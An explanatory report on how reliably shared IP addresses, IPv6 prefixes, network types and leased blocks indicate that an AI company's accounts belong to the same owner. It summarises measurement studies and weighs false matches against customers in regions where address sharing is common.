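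The two methods covered over 60% of the networks that mainly connect end users. CGNAT appeared in 17% to 18% of those networks, excluding mobile operators, and in more than 90% of mobile networks. These percentages count networks, not the people behind a CGNAT. In a separate survey of 75 internet providers, those with CGNAT typically used it for only some of their subscribers.

Hsu and colleagues instead looked for any address shared by many people, whatever technology caused the sharing. One household's requests vary erratically from hour to hour, but the combined requests of a hundred households follow a fairly smooth daily curve. The researchers split each address's hourly request counts over three weekdays into waves of different lengths. They labelled an address massively shared if its strongest wave repeated every 24 hours and its three strongest waves together explained over 70% of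 the variation. To estimate how many subscribers an address needs to pass this test, they combined traffic from addresses that each served one subscriber. The combined traffic consistently passed at about 75 subscribers in one American network and at between 45 and 160 elsewhere.

As a check, they applied the test to two large blocks in a network known to give each subscriber a separate address, and it labelled up to 2% of those addresses as massively shared. Some may really have served a business or public Wi-Fi, but an error rate near 2% would cast doubt on the finding that 1.6% of all active addresses are massively shared. The 41% share of traffic is more reliable, since mislabelled households could hardly produce that many requests. It also matters more to an investigator, because it shows how often logged requests come from crowded addresses. This share rose steadily between January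 2024 and October 2025.

Cloudflare data show a similar concentration. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* (Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues) analyses a sample of one in 1,000 requests from a single day in February 2025, with bots removed. The busiest 5% of about 196 million addresses made 55% of the requests, and one address had more than 7,000 different user agents. The number of user agents can differ from the number of people, because one person can use several browsers and many people can use the same one.

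Both studies measured visits to websites. API calls come mostly from servers, so the results apply better to sign-ups and console logins than to the calls themselves.

### Detecting CGNAT

Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to distinguish CGNAT addresses from VPN and proxy addresses and from those with a single subscriber. To collect examples of known type, they traced routes from more than 9,000 RIPE Atlas probes and looked for addresses in the 100.64.0.0/10 block, a strong sign of CGNAT. They also searched public records for address names containing terms such as "cgnat". For VPNs and proxies, they used public directories and subscribed to several services to see which addresses they received. They collected more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses and almost 900,000 addresses with one subscriber.

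The classifier used 24-hour summaries of a 1% sample of Cloudflare's request logs. Giotsas and Fayed expected diversity to be more revealing than volume, because a busy scanner makes many similar requests, while thousands of people use different devices and visit unrelated sites. The summaries also covered traces that CGNAT equipment leaves in port numbers and timing. The most useful information was the behaviour of the surrounding /24 prefix, which the summaries also included. The classifier was 98% accurate on addresses from prefixes it had not seen in training. Most of its errors were mistaking VPN or proxy addresses for CGNAT, mainly in prefixes that also served ordinary broadband customers.

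About 70% of the examples had a single subscriber, so a program that always answered "single subscriber" would have been right about 70% of the time. The classifier's 98% accuracy is much better, but the CGNAT examples came from networks whose address names or traced routes showed that they used CGNAT. The classifier may do worse on networks without such evidence.

An AI company would find it hard to build the same classifier because it sees only its customers' traffic to its own service, not their visits to millions of other sites. It would probably have to buy data on which addresses are shared or rely on internet providers to supply it. Hsu and colleagues mention an IETF document from May 2026 that proposes a way for network operators to report shared prefixes, but they do not know how many operators will use it.

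### Where the errors fall

Cloudflare's customers can limit how many requests their websites accept from one address. Giotsas and Fayed found that CGNAT addresses ran into these limits three times as often as other addresses. Yet bots made about the same share of requests on the median address (4.8% with CGNAT and 4.7% without) and a smaller share on average (7% with CGNAT and 13.1% without). CGNAT addresses probably reach the limits more often because many people's ordinary requests add up to a suspicious total. The comparison is between addresses, so it does not show that each person behind a CGNAT is limited three times as often. But when a site limits a CGNAT address, the limit affects everyone who uses it.

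The same thing can happen with accounts. Weil and colleagues noted in 2012 that some banking and social-networking sites limited the number of simultaneous logins from one address. If an AI company allowed three accounts per address, the limit would rarely affect a household with its own address. Behind a CGNAT, it might block a customer because three strangers sharing the address already had accounts.

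These errors would most affect people in regions where sharing is common. Hsu and colleagues found that massively shared addresses carried 54% of IPv4 traffic from internet providers in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, compared with 29% in North America and 23% in Europe. In Somalia they carried 97% of IPv4 traffic. Giotsas and Fayed also found more user agents per CGNAT address in Africa than on other continents. In 2016, when Africa was the only region that still had unallocated IPv4 addresses, it had the lowest rate of CGNAT, but two-thirds of its mobile networks used it.

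Giotsas and Fayed trace the inequality to the early internet, when organisations in North America and Europe received most of the large address blocks. Habib and colleagues, including Fayed, found little support for this explanation, because the number of addresses allocated per person in a country was only weakly related to how unevenly its requests or user agents were spread across its addresses. They suspect that individual providers' decisions matter more.

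However, a country with crowded addresses can still score low on this measure of unevenness. If every address had 500 users, for example, requests would be spread evenly. The result therefore does not rule out scarcity as the cause of sharing. Addresses in the same country can differ greatly, so an investigator should check the particular network.

### Giving less weight to crowded addresses

An AI company can avoid many false merges by ignoring matches at massively shared addresses. This would affect few addresses, but if the company's traffic resembled Akamai's, it would remove the address evidence from 41% of IPv4 requests, and from about half of those from internet providers in Asia, Africa and South America. Someone who ran 300 accounts from an ordinary mobile connection in Lagos would then leave almost no usable address evidence, even without trying to hide. The company would need other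 evidence, such as payment details, to link the accounts. If it instead asked everyone at a crowded address for identity documents, honest customers in these regions would again bear most of the burden.

Weighting each match by the expected number of unrelated customers at the address, as in the previous section, would preserve more evidence. If 128 households with two adults each share an address and one adult in 200 has an account, the expected number is about 1.3, and a match means a 28% chance of a shared owner. If 5,000 adults share an address but only one in 20,000 has an account, the expected number is 0.25 and the chance is 67%. Crowded addresses can still be useful evidence in countries where the company has few customers.

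An address shared by many accounts can also provide evidence about the group even when no pair of accounts stands out. If the company expects one or two customers at an address and forty accounts open there in a week, that is probably not a coincidence, though the accounts could belong to students on the same university course. The company still can't tell from the address which of the forty accounts belong together, and banning them all would also ban any unrelated customers among them.

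## How does IPv6 change what counts as the same address?

Internet providers are short of IPv4 addresses but have so many IPv6 addresses that they usually give each home a whole block, and each laptop and phone there connects from its own address. Most devices also change their IPv6 address regularly, so two accounts used on one laptop may never share an address. An investigator therefore has to compare prefixes, the leading part of the address that devices in one home have in common, and decide how long a prefix to use.

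Anthropic already faces this problem. Its page *IP addresses*, for customers setting up firewalls, lists an IPv6 block among the addresses where the company receives connections. OpenAI's API apparently still accepted only IPv4 in early 2026, according to users' posts in a thread on its developer forum, *Can anyone please tell me if the API endpoint will be getting* (2023). One user posted a lookup that returned no IPv6 address for the API. Another reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had received the request for IPv6 support, and a third was still asking for it in February 2026. The posts don't cover the website where customers sign up. A developer whose server has only IPv6 must reach an IPv4-only API through a gateway that translates between the two. The AI company then logs the gateway's IPv4 address, which other customers may share.

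### The two halves of an address

An IPv6 address has 128 bits, written as eight groups of hexadecimal digits, such as 2001:db8:10:1a00:8c3e:51f7:2b9d:e604. The first 64 bits normally identify the subnet, a single local network such as a home's Wi-Fi. The last 64 bits, called the interface identifier, specify one device's connection to that network. The subnet in this example is 2001:db8:10:1a00::/64, where the double colon stands for zeros. It contains 2⁶⁴ addresses, about 4.3 billion times as many as all of IPv4.

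The router announces the first half of an IPv6 address, and each device usually generates the second half. Devices originally derived the second half from their hardware address, a 48-bit number that the manufacturer assigns to each network card. They split this number in the middle, inserted ff:fe and flipped one bit, so the hardware address 00:11:22:33:44:55 became the identifier 0211:22ff:fe33:4455. A laptop with such an identifier keeps it at home, at work and in cafés, so any website it visits can recognise it.

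Temporary addresses prevent this kind of tracking. Under the IETF's current standard, RFC 8981, a device generates a random identifier, uses it for new connections for about a day by default, and then generates another. *Follow the Scent* (Rye, Beverly and claffy, 2021) reports that all modern desktop and mobile operating systems use random identifiers by default. A developer who uses one account on Monday and another on Thursday, from the same laptop at the same desk, will therefore normally appear at two different IPv6 addresses without trying to hide.

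Li and Freeman (2020), in *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior*, measured how quickly Facebook users' addresses change. They took several random 0.1% samples of logged-in users' traffic between January and April 2020, selecting by user, address or prefix. Over one week, the median user had nine IPv6 addresses and six IPv4 addresses. Of the pairs of user and IPv6 address seen on 19 April, 84% had not appeared in the previous 27 days, compared with 66% for IPv4. Only 1.2% of the IPv6 pairs were more than a week old, compared with 22% for IPv4.

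Newer data from Wikipedia and its sister sites are similar. These sites published the IP addresses of people who edited without logging in. *WikIPedia* (Rye and Levin, 2025) extracted 19 million IPv6 addresses from edits made between 2003 and 2024. About 64% of the IPv6 addresses appeared only once, compared with 52% of the IPv4 addresses.

The lack of a shared IPv6 address is therefore almost no evidence that two accounts have different owners, but a shared one is usually strong evidence that they used the same device. On a single day, 95% of the IPv6 addresses in Li and Freeman's sample had only one user, compared with a third of the IPv4 addresses. Over 99% of the IPv6 addresses had one or two users, and the second may often have been someone borrowing the same phone or computer.

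Some IPv6 addresses do have many users, and one had 71,000 in a week. Li and Freeman estimated that several thousand IPv6 addresses had more than 10,000 users each. The American mobile operator AT&T Mobility held 96% of these, and most of the rest belonged to Cloudflare and two hosting companies, OVH and DigitalOcean. An investigator could recognise the AT&T Mobility addresses because their last 64 bits were all zeros except for the final 16, whereas the operator's other addresses had random identifiers. Addresses with more than 1,000 users were over 12,000 times rarer in IPv6 than in IPv4.

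### How much space does one customer get?

All devices on a subnet share the first 64 bits of their addresses, so comparing only those bits removes the effect of temporary addresses. But one customer can have many subnets, because the provider delegates a prefix to the customer's router, which divides it into /64s. A /56 prefix leaves eight bits for numbering subnets, enough for 256, and a /48 leaves sixteen, enough for 65,536.

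Providers differ in how much address space they delegate to each subscriber. Rye and colleagues sent test packets into the address space of many networks and watched which router answered for which subnets. About 40% of the routers they could identify had a /56 and about 30% had a single /64. A smaller group had a /60, which contains 16 subnets. Versatel, a German provider, delegated /56s from one part of its space and /64s from another. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that another German provider, Netcologne, gives each subscriber a whole /48. They also found that mobile subscribers typically seem to get one /64.

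An investigator who compares prefixes that are too long will split one customer into several, and one who compares prefixes that are too short will merge strangers. Suppose an AI company has six accounts with these invented addresses:

| Account | First 64 bits | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2001:db8:10:1a00 | Ana, on her laptop on Monday |
| 2 | 2001:db8:10:1a00 | Ana, on the same laptop on Thursday |
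| 3 | 2001:db8:10:1a01 | Ana, on a computer on her guest Wi-Fi |
| 4 | 2001:db8:10:1b00 | Ben, another customer of Ana's provider |
| 5 | 2001:db8:20:100 | A software firm, in its office |
| 6 | 2001:db8:20:7f00 | The same firm, in its test lab |

Ana's provider delegates a /56 to each home, and the firm's provider has given it a /48. The six accounts have three owners, and the number an investigator finds depends on the comparison:

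- Full addresses give six owners, because even Ana's laptop changed its address between Monday and Thursday.
- At /64, accounts 1 and 2 come together, but account 3 stays apart and the firm is still split, so there appear to be five owners.
- At /56, all of Ana's accounts come together and Ben's stays separate. The firm remains split, so there appear to be four.
- At /48, the firm's two accounts come together, but so do Ana's and Ben's, which leaves two apparent owners and one false merge.

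Only a different length for each provider gives the right answer, /56 for Ana's and /48 for the firm's.

An IPv6 prefix can cover many unrelated subscribers. A /48 holds 256 homes if each has a /56, so matching accounts by /48 can group as many unrelated households as matching by /24 does in IPv4. If a mobile operator gives each phone a /64, a full /48 holds 65,536 subscribers. If one in 200 of them had an account, the /48 would contain about 330 accounts, and a match would be very weak evidence of a shared owner.

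Li and Freeman measured how many Facebook users prefixes of different lengths really had:

| Address or prefix | Share with only one user in a week |
|---|---|
| Full IPv6 address | 95% |
| /68 | 73% |
| /64 | 41% |
| /48 | 34% |
| /44 | 16% |
| Full IPv4 address | 23% |

The large drop at /64 is consistent with people in the same home or office sharing a subnet. The small difference between /64 and /48 can understate how much an investigator loses by comparing /48s, because these figures count a /48 with 300 households only once. A randomly chosen account is much more likely to be in that /48 than in one with a single person. An AI company would find fewer customers per prefix than Facebook did, because it has fewer customers.

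In Li and Freeman's data, no single IPv6 prefix length corresponds to one IPv4 address. IPv4 addresses most resembled /48s in the number of users and /64s in how long a user stayed. Among the addresses and prefixes where Facebook had found abusive accounts, IPv4 addresses most resembled /56s. A company that applies all its IPv4 rules to just one of these lengths will therefore get some of them wrong.

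### Finding the right length for a network

Padmanabhan and colleagues developed a way to infer the size of the delegated block from the zero bits at the end of a /64 prefix. Many home routers use the first subnet of their block and leave the others idle, so if the provider delegates a /56, the last eight of the first 64 bits are zeros, as in 2001:db8:10:1a00. At Orange in France, 99.7% of the /64s in a content delivery network's logs ended in eight zero bits. The researchers confirmed that Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Sky in Britain delegate /56s. Worldwide, 43% of the /64s on fixed lines ended in enough zero bits to infer a block size.

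An AI company could look for the same pattern in its own logs, at least for internet providers that many of its customers use. The method fails when routers pick subnet numbers at random, as many do on Deutsche Telekom's network. These routers also change the number from time to time, which changes the household's /64 but not its /56. An investigator comparing /64s might mistake this for a move to another household.

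Even a /64 does not always belong to a single customer. Plonka and Berger's *Temporal and Spatial Classification of Active IPv6 Addresses* (2015) reports that some networks put many users in the same /64, while an American mobile operator had more active /64s than subscribers. Counting the /64s active in a week could overstate or understate the number of devices by a factor of 100. Li and Freeman found 393 /64s that probably had more than 10,000 Facebook users each. The largest share of these, 21%, belonged to M247, the hosting company also prominent among Mishra's volunteers.

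Four users in Li and Freeman's sample each had IPv6 addresses in more than 1,000 /64 subnets in a week. Li and Freeman inspected the 20 users with the most addresses and found no clear sign that any of them was fake, though they could not fully explain the numbers. The top five were on mobile networks. A company that treated many subnets as proof of abuse could therefore ban someone whose phone reconnected often.

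The /64 is probably the safest default when a company doesn't know how a provider assigns addresses. It will split some customers across several prefixes, but it groups fewer strangers together than a shorter prefix would, and an honest customer can lose her account if she is wrongly grouped with someone else.

### What prefix length does to abuse detection

Li and Freeman also tested which prefix length would have been most useful for stopping abusive accounts. For each address or prefix, they calculated the share of accounts using it on one day that Facebook had labelled abusive, for example for spam. They then worked out what would have happened if, the next day, Facebook had acted against every account on the addresses or prefixes where that share exceeded a chosen threshold.

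| Compared by | Threshold | Abusive accounts caught the next day | Other users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IPv6 address | Any abusive account | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| Full IPv6 address | 10% | 13.0% | 0.01% |
| /64 | Any abusive account | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| /64 | 10% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| IPv4 address | Any abusive account | 65.8% | 27.1% |
| IPv4 address | 10% | 9.7% | 0.16% |

At the 10% threshold, comparing /64s caught 50% more abusive accounts than comparing full addresses, but affected 20 times as many other users. Both IPv6 methods caught more than IPv4 did at that threshold. Li and Freeman concluded that either could be the better choice, depending on how many mistakes a company will accept. On a service with over a billion daily users, even 0.01% is more than 100,000 people.

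Comparing /64s still missed four-fifths of the next day's abusive accounts. Facebook caught most abusive accounts within a day after they became active, so the test mainly covers short-lived accounts, whose owners often had to open new ones elsewhere. The test also measures whether abuse returns to the same /64, not whether one actor is behind it.

The abusive accounts were spread more thinly than bulk registration would suggest. About 95% of the IPv6 addresses with any abusive account had only one, and the accounts hardly clustered even at /64, though they did noticeably at /56. Some of these actors may have used several subnets of one delegated block, in which case an investigator who grouped addresses only by /64 would have missed the connection. However, Li and Freeman did not establish who owned the accounts, and a /56 can contain many separate customers.

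The /64s with abusive accounts tended to have more users than /64s overall. Only 19% of them had zero or one ordinary user, whereas 41% of all /64s had a single user. The number of users on a typical /64 is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary users share a /64 with a suspicious account.

### When the provider changes the prefix

Temporary addresses change only the last 64 bits, but a home provider may also replace the customer's prefix, which researchers call prefix rotation. In Padmanabhan's measurements, IPv6 prefixes often lasted for months, including at Comcast, Orange and BT. On 58 BT lines that had both protocols, IPv6 prefixes changed 290 times in almost six years, an average of five per line, while IPv4 addresses changed 3,714 times. For customers like these, a shared /64 remains useful evidence much longer than a shared IPv4 address, even though every device keeps generating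 new addresses inside it.

Several providers in Germany, including Deutsche Telekom, Versatel and Netcologne, changed the prefix every day. Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that ANTEL in Uruguay changed it every 12 hours and Global Village in Brazil every 48 hours. Two accounts used from the same German flat on different days may therefore not share even a /56 prefix.

An investigator could try to track a household whose prefix changes by matching on a shorter one, since most of a subscriber's successive prefixes lay within the same /40. But a /40 can hold 65,536 homes with a /56 each. At 0.01 unrelated accounts per home, as in the earlier examples, those homes would have about 655 unrelated accounts, so a /40 match is almost no evidence of a shared owner.

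At Comcast, a subscriber's IPv4 address and IPv6 prefix mostly changed at different times. If an AI company accepts both protocols and an account has used both, the one that stayed the same can connect the records from before and after the other changed. This would rarely work at Deutsche Telekom, where 91% of changes affected both within the same hour.

### Hardware-derived identifiers as a way around rotation

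Rye and colleagues showed that an outsider could follow many households through prefix rotation because their home routers still used identifiers derived from the hardware address. Website logs normally record the address of the visitor's laptop, not the router, so the researchers sent packets to random, almost certainly unused addresses inside customers' blocks. The routers replied with error messages that contained their own addresses.

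They did this every day for 44 days in the summer of 2020 in about 13,000 /48s that seemed to rotate. The replies came from 110 million hardware-derived addresses with only 9 million different identifiers, and over 70% of the identifiers appeared in more than one /64. They looked closely at three routers at Versatel, whose prefixes moved forward by a regular step each day within a /46. In a separate test, they tried to follow ten routers whose prefixes changed during one week, and found six to eight of them each day.

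To use this method, an AI company would have to probe its customers' networks, which is much more intrusive than reading its own logs, and it would still learn only that two accounts were behind the same router. Some identifiers would also be misleading. About 10,000 appeared in more than one autonomous system, in some cases on different continents on the same day, probably because a manufacturer had given several devices the same hardware address. Others moved once from one German provider to another, as expected when a household switches.

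The method was already becoming less useful when Rye and colleagues published it. They had reported the problem to a manufacturer whose devices accounted for 22% of the identifiers, and it had agreed to switch to random ones in its next software release. Hardware-derived identifiers were still common later, when *IPv6 Hitlists at Scale* (2023) reported 171.6 million of them over seven months. Only 8.7% appeared in two or more /64s, but that collection did not focus on networks with frequent rotation.

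Laptops and phones matter more to an AI company because it can read their identifiers directly from its logs. Two accounts with the same hardware-derived identifier probably used the same device, even if they connected from different countries. But few devices now have such an identifier. In Li and Freeman's sample, about 2.5% of IPv6 users had one. Rye and Levin found that the weekly share among Wikipedia editors fell from a peak of about 15% to less than 1% between 2017 and 2023.

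By December 2024 it had risen again to almost 3%. Most of the increase came from hardware addresses that do not match any registered manufacturer, which suggests that the devices generated random hardware addresses and derived the identifiers from them. Phones often keep one random hardware address for each Wi-Fi network. The resulting identifier can link two accounts on a home network even after the provider changes the prefix, but the phone will have a different identifier on the office network.

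### Customers with a large block of their own

A hosting customer who rents a /56 or a /48 may have ordinary reasons to use many of its subnets at once. For example, a web agency with forty clients might give each client's program its own /64 to keep the programs apart. If the AI company compared only /64s, the forty accounts would look unrelated. Comparing /48s would correctly show that one customer rents the machines, though the clients may own the accounts. Other hosting companies put many customers' machines in a single /64, so even accounts that share a /64 may belong to unrelated customers.

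Timing can help an investigator tell a large rented block from a home provider's prefix rotation. A household on a rotating line normally has one delegated prefix at a time, and its neighbours' prefixes change on the same schedule. At Versatel, most changes happened between midnight and 6 a.m. In a rented block, several subnets can be active in the same minute, and the customer keeps the block for as long as she pays for it. Two accounts that appear a month apart in the same rented /48 may therefore belong to the same customer, but a match a month apart on a line that rotates daily would be almost no evidence of a shared owner.

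## What does the type of network, hosting or residential, add?

Two accounts with no address or prefix in common may still use the same network, such as a broadband provider or hosting company. An investigator can also compare the kinds of network an account uses at sign-up and for its API calls. Public data link almost any address to an autonomous system (AS), and several databases label each AS by its owner's business. But the biggest networks have so many customers that sharing one is very weak evidence of a shared owner. A match on a small, obscure network would be stronger evidence, but the labels are probably least reliable for those networks.

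### From an address to a labelled network

Autonomous systems (ASes) announce their prefixes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and projects such as RouteViews collect these announcements from many networks and publish them. To map an address to an AS, an analyst finds the longest announced prefix that contains it, because routers follow the most specific route. *Sublet Your Subnet* (Du, Fontugne and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from April 2024. GCI Network announced 213.210.0.0/18, a block of 16,384 addresses, from AS8851, while Google's AS15169 announced the smaller block 213.210.33.0/24 inside it. The address 213.210.33.20 therefore maps to Google's AS, and 213.210.2.20 maps to GCI's.

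The Center for Applied Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA), a research group in San Diego, does this work in advance. CAIDA's *Routeviews Prefix to AS mappings Dataset (pfx2as) for IPv4 and IPv6* has daily files since 2005 for IPv4 and since 2007 for IPv6. An investigator should use the file from the day of the request, since a block of addresses can move to another network. Sometimes more than one AS announces the same prefix, and the routing data alone doesn't show which one carried the request.

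Finding out what kind of business runs the AS is harder. Five regional internet registries hand out addresses and AS numbers and publish records of the holders, known as WHOIS. *ASdb* (Ziv, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2021) found some kind of name in every record, but a street address in only 62% and a phone number in 45%. The registries do not publish the holder's industry. In PeeringDB, a volunteer database, operators describe their own networks. Its entries are reliable, but it covered only 15% of the ASes in a random sample. IPinfo, a company that sells data about addresses, covered 30% and used four labels (internet provider, hosting, education and business).

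Ziv and colleagues built a system that combines such sources and sorts the owners into 17 industries and 95 subcategories. It starts with PeeringDB and IPinfo. Unless PeeringDB identifies an internet provider, the system finds the owner's website, mostly from email addresses in the registry record, and translates its text into English. It then runs two classifiers on the text, one for internet providers and one for hosting companies. It also looks up the owner in three commercial databases of companies and websites. If sources agree, the system uses the categories they share. Otherwise, it uses the source that has been most accurate in the past.

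On a fresh random sample of 150 ASes, the system covered 96% and was 93% accurate for industries. Its 75% accuracy for subcategories is more relevant here, because internet providers and hosting companies are subcategories of the same industry. Its F1 score was 0.81 for internet providers and 0.65 for hosting companies, where 1 is perfect and both wrong labels and missed cases lower the score. The 0.65 is rough because a sample of 150 contains few hosting companies. In an earlier test, one classifier labeled the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology a hosting company because its home page was full of words such as "cloud" and "computing".

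Piotto, Beiró and colleagues (2026), in *Linnaeus*, trained a newer classifier on 1,870 hand-labelled networks. It combines a language model, which works from names and websites, with measurements such as the estimated number of users behind each AS. When it labelled an AS as an access network (one that connects homes and businesses), it was right 85% of the time, and it found 72% of the access networks. For hosting companies, the figures were 54% and 41%. The team also found errors in the older system's labels, which listed the chipmaker NVIDIA as a museum and Cloudflare as a government body.

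These scores count every AS equally, regardless of size. An AI company receives much of its traffic from a few well-known clouds, which an analyst can quickly label by hand, so the share of requests with a wrong label is probably much smaller than the share of ASes with one. New networks are another weak point, because Ziv and colleagues counted about 21 newly registered ASes a day in the winter of 2020–21, while Stanford Empirical Security Research Group's *Autonomous Systems Database*, the public version of their system, gets new labels only about once a year.

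### One company, several kinds of network

A single label also fails when an operator has several kinds of customer. IPinfo's *Classifying ASNs in our ASN database* cites Signet, a company whose three ASes IPinfo labels as hosting, internet provider and business. Other companies run everything through one AS. Piotto and colleagues allowed several labels per AS, and about 11% of the ASes with any label had more than one.

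If a provider sells broadband and rents out servers through the same AS, labeling the whole AS "residential" or "hosting" will be wrong for some of its addresses. The investigator then needs labels for individual blocks. She may find clues in the registry's entries for smaller blocks, in the names that operators give their addresses, or in the timing of traffic, since requests from homes drop off at night. Commercial proxy databases also label addresses below the AS level, but they mark whether an address is a proxy, not whether its network is residential or hosting, and they contain errors too.

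Comparing AS numbers can also miss a connection. For example, two accounts in different Signet ASes use the same company's network. CAIDA's *Inferred AS to Organization Mapping Dataset* uses registry records to group ASes by owner, and APNIC's *Mapping ASNs to organizations with ASINT* (2025) describes a Virginia Tech tool that adds company websites and merger records. Registry records alone can miss much of this shared ownership, because a company may register its subsidiaries as separate organisations. Du and colleagues found that Vodafone had registered 17 of them.

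### Why data-centre traffic is normal for an API

API calls ordinarily come from data centres, because customers' software runs on rented servers. An AI company that treated a data-centre address as a warning would therefore flag ordinary customers. Consumer websites can use that rule because people normally browse from homes, offices and phones, while bots often run on rented servers. This conclusion is based on how developers use APIs, not on published measurements of API traffic, but the difference between API and website traffic is probably large.

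Suppose that 3% of an online shop's genuine visitors and 60% of its bots connect from hosting networks. A connection from a hosting network then multiplies the odds that a visitor is a bot by 20. If 80% of honest API customers and 85% of accounts opened in bulk make their calls from hosting networks, a call from a hosting network multiplies the odds that an account was opened in bulk by only 1.06.

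The type of network is even less useful for deciding whether two particular accounts share an owner. Of unrelated accounts, 80% call from hosting networks, so if both accounts do, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8). The other 20% call from home connections, so the ratio for two accounts that both use one is at most 5 (1 divided by 0.2).

Calls from a home connection are less common in this example but give little cause for concern, since students and developers test programs on their laptops. A key used all night from hundreds of home connections is harder to explain, though a careless developer may have built it into an app that runs on users' phones.

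Sign-ups and console logins normally come from a person's browser, so a hosting network is more unusual for them than for API calls. However, company VPNs and hosted coding platforms produce sign-ups from hosting networks every day.

### Large and small networks

As before, the AI company in this example has one million accounts, and the owner of the first account has one other on average. The chance that an owner uses the same network for both is 60%.

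| Shared network | Unrelated accounts there | *u* | *m*/*u* | Probability of one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large cloud | 300,000 | 30% | 2 | about 0.0002% |
| Mid-sized hosting company | 2,000 | 0.2% | 300 | about 0.03% |
| Small hosting company | 3 | 3 in 1 million | 200,000 | about 17% |

A match at the large cloud only doubles the tiny odds of a shared owner. After a match at the small hosting company, the odds are still five to one against a shared owner, which is enough to justify a closer look but not a ban. A match at the mid-sized company, in the middle row, becomes useful when an investigator already has a reason for suspicion. If two accounts have similar company names and she puts the probability of one owner at 20%, that match raises it to about 99%, while a match at the large cloud raises it to only 33%.

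As with addresses, the calculation assumes that other customers are spread at random, but a small hosting company may be popular with members of one programming forum. A network can also be rare in the logs because the AI company has few customers in the network's country. If half of all customers in a country use one provider, then two accounts sharing that provider is at most twice as strong as evidence as the two accounts sharing the country.

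Accounts that use the same IP address at the same time are necessarily on the same autonomous system (AS), so an investigator should not count the shared AS as additional evidence that they have the same owner.

### Sign-up from one network, calls from another

A mismatch between the networks that an account uses can look suspicious, but most mismatches have a dull explanation.

| Pattern in the logs | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation |
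|---|---|---|
| Sign-up from a home, calls from a cloud | A developer has put her program on a server | Somebody opens accounts and passes the keys to a reseller |
| Sign-up and logins from a hosting network | The staff use a company VPN | A program opens accounts automatically |
| Sign-up in one country, calls from another | The customer rents servers abroad | The customer has sold the account |
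| Calls suddenly move to a new network | The firm has changed its cloud provider | A thief is using the key |
| Ten accounts sign up from ten networks and call from one small hosting company | An agency runs the servers for ten clients | One actor controls all ten accounts |

The five-person firm described earlier fits the first pattern, and an AI company that flagged this pattern would flag many of its best customers. The last pattern is more informative about ownership, because the accounts all appear somewhere the company expects few customers. The ten accounts could still have separate owners who share a technician.

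A combination of networks can be rarer than either network alone. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 signs up through a certain regional broadband provider and one in 500 calls the API from a certain small hosting company. If these choices were independent, only one customer in 500,000 would do both. But the hosting company may serve many businesses in the same region, in which case the combination is far more common among unrelated customers than one in 500,000.

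### Leased addresses

Registry records name the holder of an address block, who may have rented it to somebody else. ARIN (2023), the registry for a region that includes the United States and Canada, describes leasing as providing addresses separately from connectivity. The tenant gains no permanent registration rights and does not have to appear in the public record. It can announce the block from its own AS or ask a cloud company to do so. The small block in Google's AS, for example, was leased. The registry records led to GCI Network, which held the surrounding block, and to a broker, but not to the tenant.

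A label based on the registered holder of an address block can be badly wrong. Du and colleagues found that Radiografica Costarricense, a Costa Rican telecoms company, was probably leasing out 114 prefixes, and that hosting companies such as M247 were among those announcing the most leased prefixes. An analyst who relied on the registered holder could therefore mistake a data-centre machine for a customer's home. Using the AS that announces the block avoids this error, unless a broadband provider announces the block itself and connects a customer's servers.

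Registries do not record leases, so Du and colleagues had to infer them. They arranged the registries' address blocks in a tree, with blocks allocated directly by a registry at the top and blocks passed on by their holders at the bottom. A holder normally also provides the internet connection for customers it assigns addresses to. The researchers therefore counted a bottom block as leased if the AS that announced it had no known business relationship with the holder's network.

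By this method, 4.1% of announced IPv4 prefixes were leased in April 2024. Leased blocks are mostly small, so they made up only 0.9% of announced address space. *From Scarcity to Opportunity* (Degen, Du and colleagues, 2025) repeated the inference for the month ending 10 February 2025 and estimated that 6.1% of prefixes were leased.

In a test on 14,856 prefixes of known status, 98% of the inferred leases were real, and the method found 82% of the real leases. The known leases came from registered brokers and the other prefixes from five large internet providers, which probably made leases easier to identify than they usually are. Outside the test, Du and colleagues found over a thousand apparent leases by PSINet, a provider that closed in 2002. Most were false, because the data did not show that another company had taken over PSINet. Degen and colleagues checked 366 prefixes that had disappeared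 from two brokers' listings and found only 129 among the inferred leases. Some holders of the other prefixes may have withdrawn their offers, and the method cannot detect a lease until somebody announces the prefix.

Short leases also limit how long a match on a block remains useful. Of about 20,000 leases that Degen and colleagues followed, 44% lasted one month, although some of these may have been brief routing changes rather than leases. Two accounts that used the same /24 in January and April could therefore belong to successive tenants. Routing history can help reveal this, because a change in the AS announcing the block often marks a change of tenant. But if both accounts used the block during one lease, the match can be strong evidence even inside a huge cloud, since a single tenant may control all 256 addresses. The evidence is much weaker if that tenant is a VPN company with thousands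 of subscribers.

Leased prefixes were also 2.89 times as likely as others to appear on a blocklist designed to avoid false alarms, but on an average day only 0.52% of leased prefixes were listed, compared with 0.18% of others. So a lease is a poor reason to suspect a customer, and it is no evidence that two customers are the same.

### Locations that operators declare themselves

Investigators also use databases that assign a country or city to an IP address, for example to notice when an account's apparent location moves across an ocean in five minutes. Some of this information comes from the network operators. *A Format for Self-Published IP Geolocation Feeds* (Kline, Duleba and colleagues, 2020) defines a geofeed, a simple file in which an operator lists its prefixes with a country, region and city. Kline and colleagues advise users to check that the publisher controls the prefixes and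 that the locations are right, but they let users decide how to check, and users may treat the whole file as a hint.

Even an honest declaration can go out of date quickly. The IETF uses the same IP prefixes at successive conferences and updates their declared location in its geofeed each time. In November 2019 the geofeed listed them in Singapore, and a database that missed the next update would have continued to list them there after the conference moved.

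Gasser (2026), in *Geoflaw*, collected more than 5,000 geofeeds covering 1.6 million prefixes. Each week, 12% to 20% of the links to these files did not work, and one in five of the files he could download broke the format's rules. About 281,000 prefixes appeared in more than one geofeed, and only 3,800 of them (about 1.4%) had conflicting locations. The other locations could still be wrong, because two files can repeat the same mistake. Gasser works for IPinfo, which sells location data.

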